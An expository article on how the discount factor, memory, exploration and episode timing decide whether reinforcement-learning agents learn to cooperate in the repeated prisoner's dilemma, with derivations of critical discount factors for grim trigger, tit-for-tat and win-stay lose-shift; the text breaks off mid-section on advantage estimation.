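# Discount factors, episode length and cooperation among deep reinforcement learners

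## What a learner's horizon is and how it bears on cooperation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, and its only measure of success is a number called the reward. An action can affect later rewards as well as the immediate one, so the agent needs a way to weigh them against each other. It usually does this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 written γ (or δ in economics), which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. An agent with γ = 0 counts only the next reward, while an agent with γ = 0.99 gives a reward a hundred steps later about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

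When several agents learn in the same environment, the discount factor γ also affects how they treat one another. An agent that gains by cheating a partner now may lose the partner's cooperation later, and γ sets how much that later loss counts. Game theorists call the influence of expected future interactions on present behavior the shadow of the future. In an experiment with learning agents, this influence depends partly on γ, which the experimenter may have chosen without considering cooperation.

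### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the temptation to cheat. Two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and each receives a payoff that depends on both choices. Each cell below gives the agent's payoff first and the partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
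| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are T = 5 for cheating a cooperator, R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for being cheated. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Most authors also require 2R > T + S, so that two agents earn more per round by cooperating steadily (6 between them) than by taking turns cheating each other (5).

An agent gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever its partner does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Two agents that meet once and maximise their own payoffs therefore both defect, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have got if both had cooperated.

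Repetition changes this because the same two agents play round after round and both see every action, so each can base its action on what happened before. A policy gives the probability of each action given what the agent has observed so far. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the repeated game as a decision process whose state is the entire history of play. That description is exact, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With four possible joint actions per round, there are over a million histories after ten rounds. Experimenters often give the learner a summary instead. The smallest useful summary is the previous round's joint action, and a policy that uses only this is called a memory-one policy.

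Three conditional strategies recur in this literature. Grim trigger cooperates until its partner defects, then defects forever. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous action. Win-stay lose-shift, which Nowak and Sigmund championed in a 1993 paper in *Nature*, repeats its previous action after a payoff of T or R and switches after P or S.

Grim trigger, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift differ mainly in how long they punish. If two cooperating agents use the same strategy and one defects once by mistake, the strategy determines whether cooperation resumes. Under grim trigger, it never does. Under tit-for-tat, the agents take turns defecting forever. Under win-stay lose-shift, both defect for one round, receive the low payoff of 1, and therefore switch back to cooperating.

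### Returns, values and Q-learning

A reinforcement learner tries to maximise its expected discounted return, the sum of its future rewards with each one shrunk according to its distance:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ). Permanent mutual cooperation is therefore worth 3/(1−γ), and permanent mutual defection 1/(1−γ).

A value function gives the return an agent can expect from each state if it follows a given policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) gives the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. Both are recursive, because the current value equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value at the next step.

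Q-learning, one of the oldest algorithms in the field, turns the recursion into a learning rule. The agent keeps a table with one estimate for each state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state, and the learning rate α controls how far each experience moves the estimate. The agent updates without waiting for the game to end, using its current estimate of the next state's value in place of rewards it has not yet observed, which is called bootstrapping.

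The discount factor γ limits how much weight a learner can give to future losses, but the learner must first discover those losses through play. Suppose the state is the previous joint action, every entry in the value table starts at zero, and the learning rate α is 0.1. Both agents cooperated last round, and the partner cooperates again. If the learner defects, it receives 5 and its estimate for defecting rises to 0.5. If it cooperates, it receives 3 and its estimate for cooperating rises to 0.3. Defection looks better at every value of γ, because γ multiplies an estimate of the next state that is still zero. Retaliation can affect this comparison only after the learner has played on from the state that follows its own defection, found that state to be poor, and passed that information back through later updates.

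A table can hold values for the four states of a memory-one game, but it is impractical for a game in which the agent sees a screen of pixels. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights that takes an observation and returns an estimate for each action. In deep Q-learning, training moves the network's output toward the same target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Another family of methods trains a network that outputs action probabilities directly, often using value estimates from a second network to judge the actions. The discount factor has the same role in both. With a network, however, an update after one observation also changes the estimates for other observations, including ones the agent rarely meets, such as the rounds after a betrayal once both sides have settled into cooperating. A feedforward network that receives only the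 current observation cannot respond to a past action unless that observation contains some trace of it. A recurrent network can learn to do so because it carries an internal state from one step to the next.

### Learning alongside another learner

The simplest way to put two such agents in one game is to make them independent learners. Each runs its own algorithm, learns from its own reward and treats the other agent as part of its environment. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called the single-agent framework behind this approach "solipsistic" because other agents can appear in it only as parts of the environment with fixed behaviour.

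The approach is sound when the partner's behaviour really is fixed. A partner that always plays tit-for-tat, for example, repeats whatever the learner did last, so the learner faces an ordinary problem with two states, one in which the partner is about to cooperate and one in which it is about to defect. The learner does not need to know that another agent exists. It only has to learn that defecting leads to the worse of the two states. Q-learning can therefore find the best reply, and γ has its usual meaning.

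The guarantee no longer holds when the partner also learns. Garrido-Merchán notes that an independent learner faces a single-agent decision process when its partners are frozen, but not during a training run in which all the agents are changing at once. As the partner changes, the same action in the same state can earn a different reward later in training than it did earlier, so the learner's old estimates become outdated.

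Training usually proceeds in episodes, and the game restarts after each one, which further limits the learner's horizon. A partner can respond to being cheated within the episode, by defecting in the next round, or across episodes, by gradually learning a less trusting policy. The return that the learner maximises reflects only the first kind of response, because it excludes rewards from later episodes. Raising γ gives more weight to later rewards within the current episode, but it does not make the learner account for how its behaviour will change what its partner learns.

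### Patience, or the chance that the game continues

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) compares two standard readings of the discount factor. On one reading, γ expresses a preference about time. A reward t steps away is worth γᵗ times the same reward now, because the agent is impatient or because money loses value. The corresponding interest rate is (1−γ)/γ per step, or about 11% for γ = 0.9 and about 1% for γ = 0.99.

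On the other reading the agent is perfectly patient and the game may stop. After every round it continues with probability γ and ends with probability 1−γ. A reward t rounds ahead then reaches the agent only if the game survives t chances to end, and the probability of that is γᵗ. The expected undiscounted total is therefore

E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + γ²E[r₂] + …

which is the expected discounted return again, term for term. An agent that maximises expected reward ranks all policies identically in the two cases. This is why a result about impatient players carries over to patient players in a game of uncertain length, and why economists who study cooperation in the laboratory can stand in for a discount factor with a random stopping rule.

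However, the equivalence holds only for expected reward. At γ = 0.9, steady mutual cooperation is worth 30 on either reading, but in the version that stops at random, one game in ten ends after a single round, with a total reward of 3. This variation would matter to a risk-averse agent.

Dewanto and Gallagher point out that the chance of stopping must also be independent of what the agents do. If a cheated partner can walk away, defection shortens the game, and a constant γ cannot represent that effect.

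The agent must also know the stopping rate. An appendix to *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) covers the case where it doesn't, in continuous time. If the game ends at a constant rate λ, its chance of lasting to time t is e^(−λt). If the agent's belief about λ follows a gamma distribution with parameters α and β (this α is not the learning rate), averaging over that belief gives a reward at time t a weight of (1 + t/β)^(−α), which is hyperbolic discounting. With α = 1 and β = 10, a reward loses half its weight in the first 10 steps and takes another 20 to lose half of what remains, where exponential discounting would take another 10. The decline slows because the longer the game has lasted, the more reason the agent has to think that λ is low.

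Many environments involve neither impatience nor random stopping, so neither reading applies. Dewanto and Gallagher call the discount factor artificial in such cases. This matters when an experimenter trains agents on discounted return but reports their total reward, because the agents may maximise discounted return well and still score badly on total reward.

### How far ahead a learner counts

Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99 are numerically close but describe very different agents. Two conversions make the difference easier to see. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the sum of all the weights and roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count. If γ is read as the probability that the game continues after each round, the effective horizon is also the expected number of rounds. The half-life, ln(0.5)/ln(γ), is the number of steps after which a reward has lost half its weight.

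| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight of a reward 10 steps ahead | Value of permanent mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.001 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.35 | 30 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.90 | 300 |

The effective horizon is a rule of thumb, and rewards beyond it still count. At γ = 0.99, about 37% of the total weight belongs to rewards more than 100 steps away. For a loss that arrives at a known delay, the half-life is usually more informative. A punishment that begins 10 steps after the offence keeps 90% of its weight at γ = 0.99, about a third at γ = 0.9 and almost none at γ = 0.5. These delays are measured in environment steps. Each step is one round in the matrix game above, but this need not hold in a game where an agent has to move somewhere before it can cheat.

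*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) uses "effective horizon" in a second sense, to mean roughly how many steps of lookahead search a task requires to identify the next optimal action. This is a property of the task and cannot be determined from the discount factor γ.

### Today's gain against tomorrow's retaliation

A learner does better by cooperating when the future loss from a partner's retaliation outweighs the immediate gain from cheating. The gain is T − R, or 2 points, and is not discounted. Each later round of mutual defection that replaces a round of mutual cooperation loses the learner R − P, also 2 points, multiplied by γ for every round of delay. Whether the total loss exceeds the gain depends on how long the partner punishes and how fast the discount weights fall.

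Against a partner that plays grim trigger, continued cooperation is worth 30 at γ = 0.9. Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 14. At γ = 0.2, cooperation is worth 3.75 and cheating 5.25, so the best reply changes from cooperating to cheating even though the partner, the payoffs and the punishment are the same. The critical discount factor, the lowest γ at which grim trigger is a best response to itself, lies between these two values and depends on both the payoffs and the strategy.

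All of this assumes that the partner retaliates. If the partner's policy ignores past moves, defecting now does not reduce later rewards, so defection is the best reply at any γ. Garrido-Merchán notes that policies without memory can sustain only mutual defection in this game, while a single bit of memory is enough for grim trigger or tit-for-tat. Even at γ = 0.99, a long horizon gives a learner no incentive to cooperate if its partner's network cannot detect whether the learner has just defected.

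Even with memory, patience does not guarantee cooperation. An equilibrium is a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other, and permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium of the repeated game at every γ. By the folk theorem, which Fudenberg and Maskin proved for discounted games in 1986, almost any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each agent more than 1 is also an equilibrium outcome if the agents are patient enough. With the payoffs used here, that includes 3 for each agent, but also 4.3 for one and 1.01 for the other. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a reported cooperation rate measures the agents' memory and discount factor at least as much as the learning algorithm. This follows from the theorem as a claim about which outcomes can be sustained in equilibrium, but the theorem does not determine which of them two neural networks will reach from random play.

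## Computing how patient the agents must be

Against a partner that plays grim trigger, the best reply changes from cheating to cooperating somewhere between γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.9. The threshold is the γ at which the discounted return from cooperating forever equals the discounted return from the most profitable way of cheating. It depends on the partner's strategy, which determines the payoffs a cheater receives later.

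### Grim trigger

A learner that always cooperates with a grim-trigger partner receives R in every round, which is worth R/(1−γ). If it defects, it receives T once, and the partner then defects in every later round whatever the learner does. The learner's best course from that point is to defect as well and receive P each time. Cooperation is at least as good as cheating when

R/(1−γ) ≥ T + γP/(1−γ)

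Multiplying both sides by 1−γ gives

R ≥ T(1−γ) + γP

and collecting the terms in γ gives

γ(T−P) ≥ T−R, or γ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the critical discount factor is 2/4, or 1/2. At γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5.00 and cheating 5.67. At γ = 0.5 both are worth 6.00, and at γ = 0.6 cooperating is worth 7.50 and cheating 6.50. The learner gains nothing by waiting to cheat, since it faces the same comparison after any number of cooperative rounds. Multiplying all the payoffs by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change the threshold.

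Garrido-Merchán concludes from these numbers that an experimenter who finds defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 has measured the threshold of 1/2 and learned nothing about the learning algorithm. This is right if the agents' policies punish defection the way grim trigger does, but other policies have other thresholds.

### Tit-for-tat

A tit-for-tat partner stops retaliating as soon as the learner cooperates again, which gives the learner more ways to cheat. If it defects forever, the partner defects from the second round on, and the comparison is the same as for grim trigger. But the learner can also defect in one round and cooperate in the next. It then receives T, followed by S while the partner retaliates, after which the partner is ready to cooperate again. Repeating this cycle yields T, S, T, S and so on, with a return of (T + γS)/(1−γ²). Cooperation is at least as good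 when

R/(1−γ) ≥ (T + γS)/(1−γ²)

Multiplying both sides by 1−γ², which equals (1−γ)(1+γ), gives

R(1+γ) ≥ T + γS

γ(R−S) ≥ T−R, or γ ≥ (T−R)/(R−S)

This is 2/3 in the present game, so alternating is the deviation that sets the threshold.

| γ | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, defecting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.00 | 5.67 | 5.95 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.67 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 6.50 | 7.81 |
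| 0.8 | 15.00 | 9.00 | 13.89 |

At γ = 0.6, a learner would cooperate with a grim-trigger partner but defect against a tit-for-tat partner every other round. Defecting once against tit-for-tat and cooperating from then on increases the learner's return under the same condition as alternating does, because alternating repeats the same two-round sequence.

With other payoffs, permanent defection may be the harder deviation to deter. This happens when T + S is less than R + P, and the threshold is then (T−R)/(T−P), as for grim trigger. It is safest to compute both expressions and take the larger.

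### The best reply as a two-state problem

A list of deviations may leave out the one that matters. If the partner's strategy is fixed and simple, the learner's problem can instead be solved outright. Against tit-for-tat there are only two states, one in which the partner is about to cooperate (C) and one in which it is about to defect (D), and the learner's current action becomes the next state. At γ = 0.6 the values of the two states satisfy

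V(C) = max[ 3 + 0.6 V(C), 5 + 0.6 V(D) ]

V(D) = max[ 0 + 0.6 V(C), 1 + 0.6 V(D) ]

where the first entry in each bracket is for cooperating and the second for defecting. Garrido-Merchán's solution is V(C) = 7.8125 and V(D) = 4.6875, which is easy to check. In state C, defecting is worth 5 + 0.6 × 4.6875 = 7.8125 and cooperating 7.6875. In state D, cooperating is worth 0.6 × 7.8125 = 4.6875 and defecting 3.8125. The best reply therefore defects when the partner is about to cooperate and cooperates when the partner is about to defect, which is the alternating pattern again. In state C the two actions differ by only 0.125, less than 2% of the value.

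Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, solved the same problem for general payoffs. For the payoffs used here, their formulas give the best reply to tit-for-tat as permanent defection when γ is below 1/4, alternating defection and cooperation when γ is between 1/4 and 2/3, and unconditional cooperation when γ is above 2/3.

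The method works for any fixed partner whose strategy is a finite-state machine. A partner with k states gives the learner a problem with k states, and n−1 such partners give it a problem with kⁿ⁻¹ states.

### Win-stay lose-shift

When two agents play win-stay lose-shift and one of them cheats, a single round of mutual defection follows before cooperation resumes. The cheater's payoffs are T, P and then R in every round, so only the first two rounds differ from steady cooperation:

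R + γR ≥ T + γP

γ(R−P) ≥ T−R, or γ ≥ (T−R)/(R−P)

In this game the threshold is 2/2, or 1, so no γ below 1 is high enough. The learner's best reply is to defect in every round. Its partner returns to cooperation after each round of mutual defection, so the learner collects 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. At γ = 0.6 this is worth 8.75, compared with 7.50 for cooperating. At γ = 0.99 it is worth 301, compared with 300.

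This result depends on the payoffs and is not a general weakness of the strategy. Usui and Ueda show that win-stay lose-shift can be a best response to itself only if T + P < 2R. With the payoffs used here (5, 3, 1 and 0), both sides equal 6, so it cannot be an equilibrium. Raising R from 3 to 3.5 lowers the threshold to 0.6. Anyone studying whether learners find win-stay lose-shift should therefore check the payoffs first.

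### Milder punishment needs more patience

Each of these conditions compares the same immediate gain, T − R, with a different loss. The table gives the loss from cheating once and then returning to normal play in the best way available to the cheater. The last column uses Usui and Ueda's example, with T = 6, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0.

| Partner's strategy | What the cheater loses later | Discounted loss with 5, 3, 1, 0 | Critical γ with 5, 3, 1, 0 | Critical γ with 6, 4, 1, 0 |
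|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | R − P in every later round | 2γ/(1−γ) | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Tit-for-tat | R − S in one round | 3γ | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | R − P in one round | 2γ | 1 | 2/3 |

Tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift both punish a defection for one round, but the defector loses more when restoring cooperation with tit-for-tat. It has to cooperate while its partner defects, so it receives 0 in that round, compared with 1 against win-stay lose-shift.

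Intermediate punishments have intermediate thresholds. If the partner answers a betrayal with two rounds of mutual defection and then cooperates again, the loss is 2γ + 2γ², and the critical discount factor is about 0.62. With three rounds it is about 0.54. Such a partner has to count the rounds since the betrayal, which a memory-one policy cannot do. Garrido-Merchán therefore advises choosing the recurrent architecture and the discount factor together, since the punishments a network can represent determine how much patience cooperation requires.

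Even when γ is above the threshold, the incentive to cooperate can be small. At γ = 0.9, which is above the threshold for both grim trigger and tit-for-tat, a learner that defects against a grim-trigger partner loses 16 of the 30 points it would get by cooperating. A learner that defects once against a tit-for-tat partner loses only 0.7. Cooperation is the best reply in both cases, but a learner whose value estimates are off by 3% could easily miss this against tit-for-tat.

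### Why patience is useless without memory

The action values show why no γ makes cooperation pay against a partner whose policy ignores the past. The same discounted future appears in Q(C) and in Q(D) and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, which leaves only the difference in immediate payoff:

Q(C) − Q(D) = R − T = −2 if the partner cooperates

Q(C) − Q(D) = S − P = −1 if the partner defects

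The advantage of defection does not depend on the discount factor γ, so it is the same at γ = 0.999 as at γ = 0. If neither agent's policy uses the past, defection is better for both, and mutual defection is the only pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other.

### The folk theorem and the bound it leaves unspecified

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, set out the conditions under which the folk theorem holds for discounted games. The theorem applies to a finite game in which every agent sees all past actions. It concerns average payoffs that are feasible and give each agent more than its minmax payoff. Payoffs are feasible if some mixture of the outcomes in the payoff table produces them. An agent's minmax payoff is the lowest that the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it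 can. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, the minmax payoff is 1, because an agent facing permanent defection can choose between payoffs of 0 and 1.

Fudenberg and Maskin further require either that there are only two players or that the set of such payoffs has full dimension, meaning as many dimensions as there are players. Full dimension makes it possible to punish one player without punishing everyone else in the same way. Garrido-Merchán's version also assumes a random signal that all agents see, such as a shared random seed. Without this signal, the payoffs can still come arbitrarily close to the target.

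Under these conditions, every such set of payoffs has a bound below 1, and the repeated game has a subgame perfect equilibrium with those payoffs for every γ above that bound. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best reply after every history, including histories that would arise only if someone made a mistake. An agent therefore cannot rely on a threat it would not want to carry out.

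The theorem guarantees that the bound exists but does not give its value. For agreements enforced by grim trigger, the version that *Test-then-Punish* (2026) restates, the value can be computed with the method used above. Mutual cooperation needs γ of at least 1/2. The lopsided outcome from the previous section, which gives one agent 4.3 per round and the other 1.01, needs a much higher γ if the shared signal selects the joint action in each round. The disadvantaged agent earns only 0.01 per round more than under permanent mutual defection. These payoffs cannot be reached without some rounds in which both agents cooperate, and in those rounds the disadvantaged agent can gain 2 by cheating. It refrains only if 0.01γ/(1−γ) is at least 2, which requires γ of about 0.995. The effective horizon must therefore be at least 2 rounds for mutual cooperation and about 200 for the lopsided outcome.

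*Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) describes the need for an additional mechanism to select any particular outcome as a weak point of the theorem. A report that two agents "reached an equilibrium" of this game therefore rules out little beyond payoffs below 1 and infeasible pairs such as 4.9 and 1.01. The agents could be cooperating fully, or one could be severely exploiting the other.

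### Which strategies survive when both agents learn

The number of candidates falls sharply if both agents must use deterministic memory-one policies and each policy must be optimal in every state. There are sixteen deterministic memory-one policies, since an agent chooses between two actions after each of the four possible joint actions. Usui and Ueda considered two agents that take turns learning, each finding its best policy while the other's stays fixed. A policy is a symmetric equilibrium of this process if it is the best reply to itself.

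For each of the sixteen policies, they assumed that both agents used it, solved the Bellman optimality equations (the recursion behind Q-learning, written for exact values), and checked whether the solution yielded the same policy. Only three passed over a range of discount factors. Permanent defection passed at every γ. Grim trigger passed above (T−R)/(T−P), and win-stay lose-shift passed above (T−R)/(R−P) when T + P < 2R. These are the thresholds derived earlier.

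Tit-for-tat failed Usui and Ueda's test despite its threshold of 2/3 because the threshold applies to agents that start out cooperating, whereas the test also covers states that follow a defection. Suppose the learner cooperated in the last round and its partner defected. A tit-for-tat partner copies the learner's last action, so it will cooperate next, just as it would after mutual cooperation. Both situations are state C of the two-state problem, so the same action must be best in both, but tit-for-tat prescribes defection in the first and cooperation in the second. Above γ = 2/3, the learner's best reply is to overlook the defection and cooperate unconditionally. Its partner's best reply is then to defect forever.

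These equations give the values that learning should converge to if the learner samples every action often enough. In one of Usui and Ueda's simulations, a learner facing a fixed grim-trigger partner settled on cooperation at γ = 0.2, even though the threshold was 2/5. This happened because the learner could cheat a cooperating partner only once, so it barely updated its estimate of the value of cheating.

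Ueda (2021), in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, extended the analysis to policies that use the last two rounds. He found three deterministic examples that are equilibria in the same sense, and proved that any equilibrium in memory-two policies remains one when both agents can learn policies with longer memory. None of these results cover random policies, and Usui and Ueda also left open whether the two agents can play differently in equilibrium.

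### A stability test for agents that learn at the same time

Independent learners usually update at the same time rather than in turns. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derived a test for this case in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*. The test takes a policy for each agent and computes the expected discounted return from each action in each state, assuming that everyone follows those policies afterwards. If the prescribed action is strictly better than every alternative, for every agent and in every state, the policies are a stable resting point of Q-learning. If the prescribed action is worse than an alternative for any agent in any state, the learning process has no equilibrium in which the agents prefer the actions those policies prescribe.

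Here "stable" means that small errors in the agents' value estimates die out. Small enough errors do not change which action any agent ranks highest, so all the agents keep behaving as before. Each agent therefore faces a fixed environment, where Q-learning corrects its errors. This is how Geng and colleagues avoid the problem of partners whose behavior changes, but it works only near the resting point. Permanent defection is also stable, and the test does not determine which stable point a given run will reach.

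The proof assumes a small learning rate and agents that store their value estimates in a table and pick a random action with a fixed probability ε. It also covers a tabular actor–critic method, in which one table holds the policy and another the value estimates. It does not cover neural networks.

Geng and colleagues study the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent that cooperates loses c and its partner gains a larger amount b. The payoffs are T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. When exploration is rare, grim trigger is stable for γ > c/b and win-stay lose-shift for γ > c/(b−c). Usui and Ueda's formulas give the same thresholds for these payoffs, even though one analysis has the agents learn in turns and the other simultaneously. Tit-for-tat fails again, because the advantage of cooperating under it has the same sign in all four states, when it would have to be positive in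 two and negative in the other two.

Learners without memory can still appear to cooperate. In the one-shot donation game, Geng and colleagues found that two Q-learners with the same, sufficiently optimistic initial estimates can settle into mostly cooperating when the exploration rate ε is below 1 − √(c/b), or about 0.29 for b = 2 and c = 1. While the agents' estimate for cooperation is higher, they rarely update their estimate for defection. When the estimate for defection is higher, both defect, and that estimate quickly falls below the one for cooperation. Defection remains the better action throughout, and the effect disappears with more exploration. When memoryless agents cooperate, it therefore makes sense to check the exploration rate before attributing the cooperation to the discount factor.

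### How exploration destabilises grim trigger

Exploration also puts an upper limit on the γ at which grim trigger is stable. The full condition is

2c / [b(1−ε)(2−ε)] < γ < 2c / [(1−ε)(bε + 2c)]

Win-stay lose-shift has only a lower limit, c / [(1−ε)(b(1−ε) − c)]. With b = 5 and c = 1, these formulas give the following ranges.

| Exploration rate ε | Grim trigger stable | Win-stay lose-shift stable |
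|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | γ above 0.20 | γ above 0.25 |
| 0.01 | γ from 0.203 to 0.985 | γ above 0.256 |
| 0.1 | γ from 0.234 to 0.889 | γ above 0.317 |

The upper limit exists because exploration lets the agents escape from punishment. A memory-one grim-trigger agent cooperates only after a round of mutual cooperation. If both agents are stuck in mutual defection and the learner cooperates anyway, it lowers its payoff that round by c. The partner's policy is to defect, but with probability ε/2 it cooperates through exploration. Mutual cooperation then resumes and lasts until the partner's next exploratory defection, which takes 2/ε rounds on average. When exploration is rare, each round of renewed cooperation gives the learner about b − c more than a round of defection.

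A very patient learner counts nearly all of those rounds. The chance of escape, ε/2, times the length of the cooperative spell, 2/ε, is 1, so each attempt loses the learner c and gains it about b − c on average. If b is more than twice c, the learner does better by continuing to try to restore cooperation than by following grim trigger's rule of defecting forever. An impatient learner discounts most of the cooperative spell and has no reason to try.

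As ε approaches zero, the upper limit on γ rises to 1, so at any fixed γ grim trigger becomes stable again once ε is low enough. With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.99, ε must be below about 0.007, and grim trigger is unstable at every ε from there to about 0.59. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 at ε = 0.01 therefore makes grim trigger unstable, while win-stay lose-shift remains stable. In Geng and colleagues' simulations at γ = 0.999, pairs that began with permanent defection went on to learn win-stay lose-shift.

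### Reputation in place of repeated meetings

In a large population, an agent may never again meet a partner it cheated, but other agents can punish it if they learn what it did. Geng and colleagues gave each agent a good or bad reputation, which its partners saw with probability q and otherwise assumed was good. In the simplest version, called image scoring, cooperating earns an agent a good reputation and defecting earns it a bad one. Agents always defect against partners they see as bad and have to learn what to do with the others.

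An agent that defects against a good partner saves c. At its next encounter the new partner sees the bad reputation with probability q and withholds b. If the agent cooperates at that encounter, its reputation is good again, so the punishment lasts one round. Cooperation with good partners is therefore stable when γqb > c, or

γq > c/b

In this condition, greater patience can make up for lower visibility, and vice versa, but only up to a point. With b = 5 and c = 1, agents need γ above 0.22 if partners see reputations 90% of the time, and above 0.4 if they see them half the time. If partners see reputations 20% of the time or less, no discount factor below 1 is enough.

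A well-known flaw of image scoring is that an agent that punishes a bad partner gets a bad reputation. Under more elaborate norms, an agent's new reputation also depends on both agents' current reputations, so defecting against a bad partner can count as justified. Researchers studying the evolution of cooperation have identified eight combinations of norm and strategy, called the leading eight, that maintain high levels of cooperation. Geng and colleagues found that all eight are stable under learning when γ > c/b, provided that agents nearly always see reputations and rarely explore. Grim trigger requires the same patience between two agents that meet in every round.

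## Fitting the discount factor to the timescale of the game

The critical discount factors of 1/2 for grim trigger and 2/3 for tit-for-tat apply per round, but a deep reinforcement learner applies γ at every environment step. Cheating and the response to it can be dozens of steps apart, so an experimenter has to convert these thresholds to per-step values before comparing them with the learner's γ.

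### From rounds to steps

If retaliation arrives k steps after the gain from cheating, the learner gives it a weight of γᵏ relative to that gain. This weight takes the place of the per-round discount factor. For a per-round threshold g, cooperation therefore requires

γᵏ ≥ g, or γ ≥ g^(1/k)

With g = 1/2 and γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.505 after 68 steps and just under 0.5 after 69, so cooperation is the best reply to grim trigger for delays of up to 68 steps. At 100 steps the weight is 0.37 and cheating is the better reply, even though γ is far above 1/2. The table gives the γ needed for cooperation at other delays, rounded up.

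| Delay in steps | Weight at γ = 0.99 | γ needed, threshold 1/2 | γ needed, threshold 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.9331 | 0.9603 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.9863 | 0.9920 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.9931 | 0.9960 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.9987 | 0.9992 |

As a rule of thumb, the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) has to be about 1.4 times the delay for grim trigger and 2.5 times the delay for tit-for-tat.

The conversion is exact if the agents receive one payoff every k steps. It also holds for grim trigger if they earn rewards at every step and the partner takes k steps to react. The cheater then gains an extra 2 per step for k steps, worth 2(1−γᵏ)/(1−γ), and afterwards loses 2 per step forever, worth 2γᵏ/(1−γ). The loss is at least as large as the gain when γᵏ ≥ 1/2. But if the cheater gains 2 only once and then loses 2 at every step from step k onwards, the condition is γᵏ ≥ 1−γ. For a delay of 100 steps, a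 γ of 0.967 is enough. Because the condition depends on when each reward arrives, it helps to write down the timing before using the table.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi et al., 2017) studies games in which cooperation and defection are whole policies carried out over many steps. In Gathering, one of these games, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. An agent hit twice disappears for a set number of steps. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps and the default γ was 0.99 per step, so the effective horizon covered a tenth of an episode. If a removal lasts 25 steps, the discount weight has fallen to 0.78 by the time the victim returns, and it must still move into range and aim before it can retaliate.

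Firing the beam earns no direct reward. The aggressor gains only by collecting apples without competition while its rival is away, so γ discounts both the reward for defecting and the punishment. This means k must be counted from when the gain arrives, not from the action that caused it.

Delays are counted in the agent's decisions. If the environment repeats each action for four frames, a delay of 100 frames is only 25 decisions. If the game can end at random, continuing with probability p after each step, the weight on a reward k steps away becomes (pγ)ᵏ. With both p and γ at 0.99, the half-life of this weight falls from 69 steps to 34.

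### Punishments the learner fails to estimate

The discount factor and the continuation probability determine the agent's objective. The length of its n-step returns, the λ of generalised advantage estimation and the training length of a recurrent network affect how well the agent can estimate that objective, but do not change it. A punishment may therefore count enough in the objective to deter cheating and still have almost no effect on what the agent learns.

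An n-step return adds up n observed rewards and then bootstraps from a value estimate:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

Ordinary Q-learning uses n = 1. If the value estimates for a policy were exact, every n would give the same expected target, but early in training they are far from exact. A loss that comes after the first n rewards affects the target only through V(sₙ), so the target omits any punishment that comes later until that estimate reflects the betrayal.

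Suppose the agent keeps its estimates in a table, the learning rate is 0.1, and the punishment comes on the hundredth step. One-step updates move information back by one state on each pass through the sequence, and each state's estimate lags about ten visits behind the next state's. Half of the loss reaches the estimate for the original defection after about 1,000 repetitions, or about 100 with 10-step returns. A partner that is also learning may stop retaliating before that happens. Leibo and colleagues' agents used one-step updates on transitions sampled from a store of recent experience, 100,000 by default, so a late punishment could affect the estimate for the decision that provoked it only through a chain of such updates. Longer returns shorten the chain, but they are noisier, and with stored experience they also include actions the agent would no longer take.

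Generalised advantage estimation is common in methods that train a policy alongside a critic, the network that estimates values. It computes how far each step departed from the critic's expectation,

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

and judges an action by the weighted sum of these errors from that step on:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

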